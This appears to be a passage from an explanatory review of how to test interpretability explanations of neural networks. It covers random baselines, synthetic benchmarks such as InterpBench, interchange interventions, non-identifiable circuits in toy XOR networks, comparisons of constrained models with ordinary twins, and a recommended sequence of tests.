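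If the control scores as well as the real model, that score doesn't support the explanation, though the explanation may still be true. Scoring clearly better than the control is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can be much better than random and still be wrong.

### Data and models with a known answer

Nobody can compare the features an autoencoder finds in a real language model with the correct ones, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time. The researchers set the autoencoders to learn exactly 3,200 features, with the correct number active at a time.

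In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four kinds of autoencoder reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every example, found 43 per cent, a difference that the reconstruction scores did not reveal. When all the features were equally common, the fourth found 99.9 per cent of them, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200.

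*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a comparable test for methods that search for circuits. It consists of 86 small transformers, each trained to perform a task with particular components. A tool called Tracr can compile a short program directly into transformer weights, but nearly all the resulting weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained network. So Gupta and colleagues used 85 compiled programs as patterns and trained new transformers to follow them. The remaining model follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had described in GPT-2.

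### Swapping a value between two inputs

Gupta and colleagues use interchange interventions to make a transformer follow a pattern and to check that it does. They run the network on one input but replace an internal value with the value it has on another input. They then make the same swap in the explanation and compare the two outputs. Causal scrubbing swaps values that should not affect the behaviour. Interchange interventions can also swap values that should change the output, and the explanation must then predict the new output correctly.

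Gupta and colleagues use the function 3x + 2 to show what can go wrong. Suppose a network adds up three internal values, A, B and C. According to the explanation, A is 3x, and B and C together contribute a constant 2. We run the network on x = 1, where the output is 5, but replace one internal value with its value from x = 4. If we replace A, the explanation predicts an output of 3 × 4 + 2 = 14. If we replace B, it predicts that the output will stay at 5.

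| Network | A | B | C | Output for x = 1 | After swapping A | After swapping B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the explanation | 3x | 0 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Splits the work | 2x | x | 2 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Has parts that cancel | 3x | x | 2 − x | 5 | 14 | 8 |

All three networks compute 3x + 2 for every input, so comparing outputs can't tell them apart. Swapping A exposes the network that splits the work. Barez and colleagues give a formula for how much of the expected change appears:

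recovery = (output after swap − original output) / (output for the other input − original output)

For this network, recovery is (11 − 5) / (14 − 5), or 0.67, where 1 would be complete.

The network with cancelling parts passes when we swap A and fails only when we swap B, which the explanation treats as irrelevant. Swapping B and C together would hide the problem again, because 3 + 4 − 2 is 5. Similarly, when Gupta and colleagues trained transformers using only swaps inside the intended circuit, components outside it still affected the output. They then penalized any change caused by swapping a component outside the circuit. The 16 main models passed both kinds of swap every time on new examples of each task. Setting outside components to zero could still change the output, so either the built-in circuits are not quite the whole mechanism or zero is a poor replacement value.

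The researchers ran five circuit-finding methods on these 16 models. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, performed best, although one gradient-based method was statistically indistinguishable from it. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns an on/off switch for every node. Earlier comparisons on a handful of circuits had found little difference between the two. The result matters for sparse models because Gao and colleagues' pruning program also learns a switch for every node. The comparison may be unfair to methods that learn switches, because they rely on gradients, which are unusually small in these models.

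Each model in *InterpBench* performs a single simple task, so it has little need for superposition. A method that succeeds on these models may therefore still fail on a large one. A failure on them is more informative. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in these models will not give faithful results for the most capable language models.

Researchers can also run swap tests directly on a constrained model. In a strict concept bottleneck, swapping "bone spur" between two X-rays always has the effect that the label predictor's weights imply, so the swap can't test faithfulness. Swapping what the explanation leaves out is more useful. In Steerling-8B, researchers could combine the residual from one text with the concepts from another and see which of the two the next word follows. Unlike removing the residual, this gives the output layer a residual of ordinary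 size. If the prediction often followed the residual, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the concepts explain it. Even if it followed the concepts, their names could still be wrong.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether explanations of networks are identifiable, using networks small enough that they could enumerate the possible circuits. The first network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

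In a network with six hidden neurons, 85 different circuits each computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, where a reading assigns a logical operation such as "and" or "or" to each neuron. That makes about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

In an even smaller network, one circuit can be read in two ways. The first neuron computes 2a + b, the second computes a + 2b, and the output is the absolute difference between them.

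| Inputs (a, b) | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first neuron is at least 2 exactly when a is 1, and the second is at least 2 exactly when b is 1. So one researcher might say that the neurons represent a and b, and that the output checks whether they differ. But the first neuron is also at least 1 exactly when either input is 1, and the second reaches 3 only when both are. Another researcher could say that the neurons represent "either" and "both", and that the output checks for "either but not both", which also fits every row.

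In this case, swapping neuron values between inputs rules out both readings. If we run the network on (0, 1) but take the first neuron's value from (1, 0), both neurons are 2 and the output is 0, while the "either but not both" reading predicts 1. If we run it on (0, 0) but take the first neuron's value from (0, 1), the output is 1, while the other reading predicts 0 because a is 0 in both inputs.

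Interchange interventions did not distinguish between two algorithms for XOR that Méloux and colleagues tested as explanations of a network they had trained. They looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed every intervention, with a total of 159 successful ways of matching steps to neurons.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

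Some of these competing explanations are nearly identical, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by one redundant connection. The two algorithms for XOR are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts what the model does and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute that ended with this reply. Critics objected that a method for finding features could work by activating pathways the model doesn't normally use. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed prediction and control. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025)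 similarly argues that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and how they want to use it. For example, someone making a crude edit to a model needs less detail than someone guaranteeing its performance.

This is reasonable if people say in advance which interventions and inputs they care about. Two explanations that agree on all of those are equally good for that purpose. It helps less with safety, where the important inputs are often ones nobody has tried.

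Others would set stricter requirements for explanations. Choosing the simplest explanation was not enough in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that a completely different one should be rejected because it uses one more neuron. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. The penalty on outside components in *InterpBench* partly does this.

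A constraint might also reduce the number of competing explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites Méloux and colleagues when it argues that post-hoc methods explain a model that nobody trained to make the explanation valid. Steerling-8B's concept layer fixes one set of directions, so there is only one sum to report for each output. But the 32 layers below it can have as many explanations as those of an ordinary transformer. Weight-sparse models could have fewer explanations or more. They have few connections per neuron, which should rule out many circuits, but they are also very wide, and width increased the number of explanations in the toy networks.

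Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers retrain an autoencoder from different random starting values, often fewer than half of the features recur. In theory, the right features can be recovered if their directions are close enough to perpendicular, which is unlikely in a model that stores many related features. Some researchers now fine-tune the language model together with its autoencoder to push the directions apart. This makes the features easier to recover, but they describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

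Researchers can test a new model by repeating the whole search for an explanation with different random starting values, as Drori did with 100 pruning runs. If two runs produce conflicting explanations, researchers can look for an intervention on which the explanations predict different results, then carry it out. If no available test can separate an explanation from a rival that has different implications for an edit someone wants to make, that counts against the explanation. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a flawed method can produce the same error every time.

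### An ordinary twin

None of these tests shows that the constraint was worth the loss in capability. To test that, researchers need to train an ordinary model on the same data and explain it with the best available post-hoc method. They then choose a set of interventions, such as deleting a component or swapping a value, and use each model's explanation to predict the effects on that model before measuring them. If the constrained model's explanations are no more accurate, the constraint has provided no benefit over the post-hoc method.

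Two measures from Barez and colleagues suit this comparison: the correlation between predicted and actual effects, and the average size of the error. Both are needed. If an explanation predicts effects of 1, 2 and 3 and the actual effects are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the average error is 2.

Gao and colleagues came fairly close to such a comparison when they found that circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same loss. But they compared size rather than the accuracy of predictions, and used their own pruning program on both models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did test predictions, using rules for where a weight should matter, and the rules did better on a sparse model than on an ordinary one of the same design. But they also applied a single method to both models, and individual weights are an unpromising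 place to look for explanations of an ordinary model. Guide Labs has already trained matching models with and without a concept layer, but the comparison in its technical report is of prediction loss.

The method used to analyze the ordinary twin can greatly change the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues looked for the circuit, or set of components, that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". Earlier work had found much smaller circuits with sparse autoencoder features than with the outputs of perceptron layers. When Arora and colleagues used the activations of neurons inside the layers instead of the outputs, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100.

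This is probably because each neuron writes to many outputs. If a neuron has activation 2 and output weights 0.3, −0.5 and 0.8, it adds 0.6, −1 and 1.6 to three outputs. Someone who counts outputs would therefore count one neuron as three components.

A better way of scoring neurons closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. The usual method adds up gradients at several points between two inputs. Arora and colleagues instead treated the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed for a given input, which makes each neuron's contribution easier to calculate. With all but about 200 neurons turned off, the model's preference for the right verb was nearly the same as before.

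The researchers also correctly predicted some effects of changing the neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they picked 23 neurons from a circuit of 257 and sorted them into six groups by their descriptions, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way the group's name suggested. When they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capitals of other states. Turning down a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions of this kind. However, the researchers chose a separate strength for each group, so they predicted only the direction of each effect, not its size.

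The sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues found could therefore shrink if a better method were used on the ordinary model. Their nodes already included neuron activations, so the factor of 100 doesn't apply to their result. But they also counted every channel of the residual stream that a neuron reads or writes, and in an ordinary model there is little reason for features to line up with those channels.

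The sparse model may still have an advantage in the number of connections. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons in Llama to recover just over 80 per cent of the preference for the right verb, and they say their circuits have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The sparse model's string-closing circuit has nine connections. A fair comparison might show that sparse models are no better for finding out which neurons matter but much better for finding out how they interact.

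Researchers also have to decide what the twins should have in common. With equal training compute, the ordinary twin of a weight-sparse model would be far more capable and probably harder to explain. Matching the prediction loss makes the explanations easier to compare but hides this gap in capability, which should be reported alongside the result. Even if the constrained model clearly did better, that would not show that its explanations apply to the ordinary twin. To test that, researchers would also have to use them to predict the effects of interventions on the ordinary twin.

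### The order of the tests

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to define the behaviour and choose the baselines before applying any method. It then makes sense to start with tests that need few resources, because their results could make the more demanding ones pointless.

1. Write down what the explanation predicts, for which interventions and on which kinds of input. Without this, almost any result can count as a success.
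2. Run every planned measure on random weights, random concepts or a nonsense task, and drop the measures that can't tell the difference.
3. If a search produced the explanation, try the search on models with known circuits. A strict concept bottleneck can skip this step.
4. Remove or swap everything the explanation leaves out, including any residual, and let an opponent choose some of the deletions. If the behaviour changes a great deal, the explanation is incomplete, and a closer look at the named parts can wait.
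5. Swap the values the explanation does name, first on familiar inputs and then on shifted ones, and compare the size of each effect with the prediction.
6. Repeat the search from new random starting values, and use further interventions to decide between explanations that disagree.
7. Compare the model with its ordinary twin. This comes last because it requires a second training run and a serious attempt to explain the result, but researchers should plan for it before training the constrained model, so that both can use the same data.
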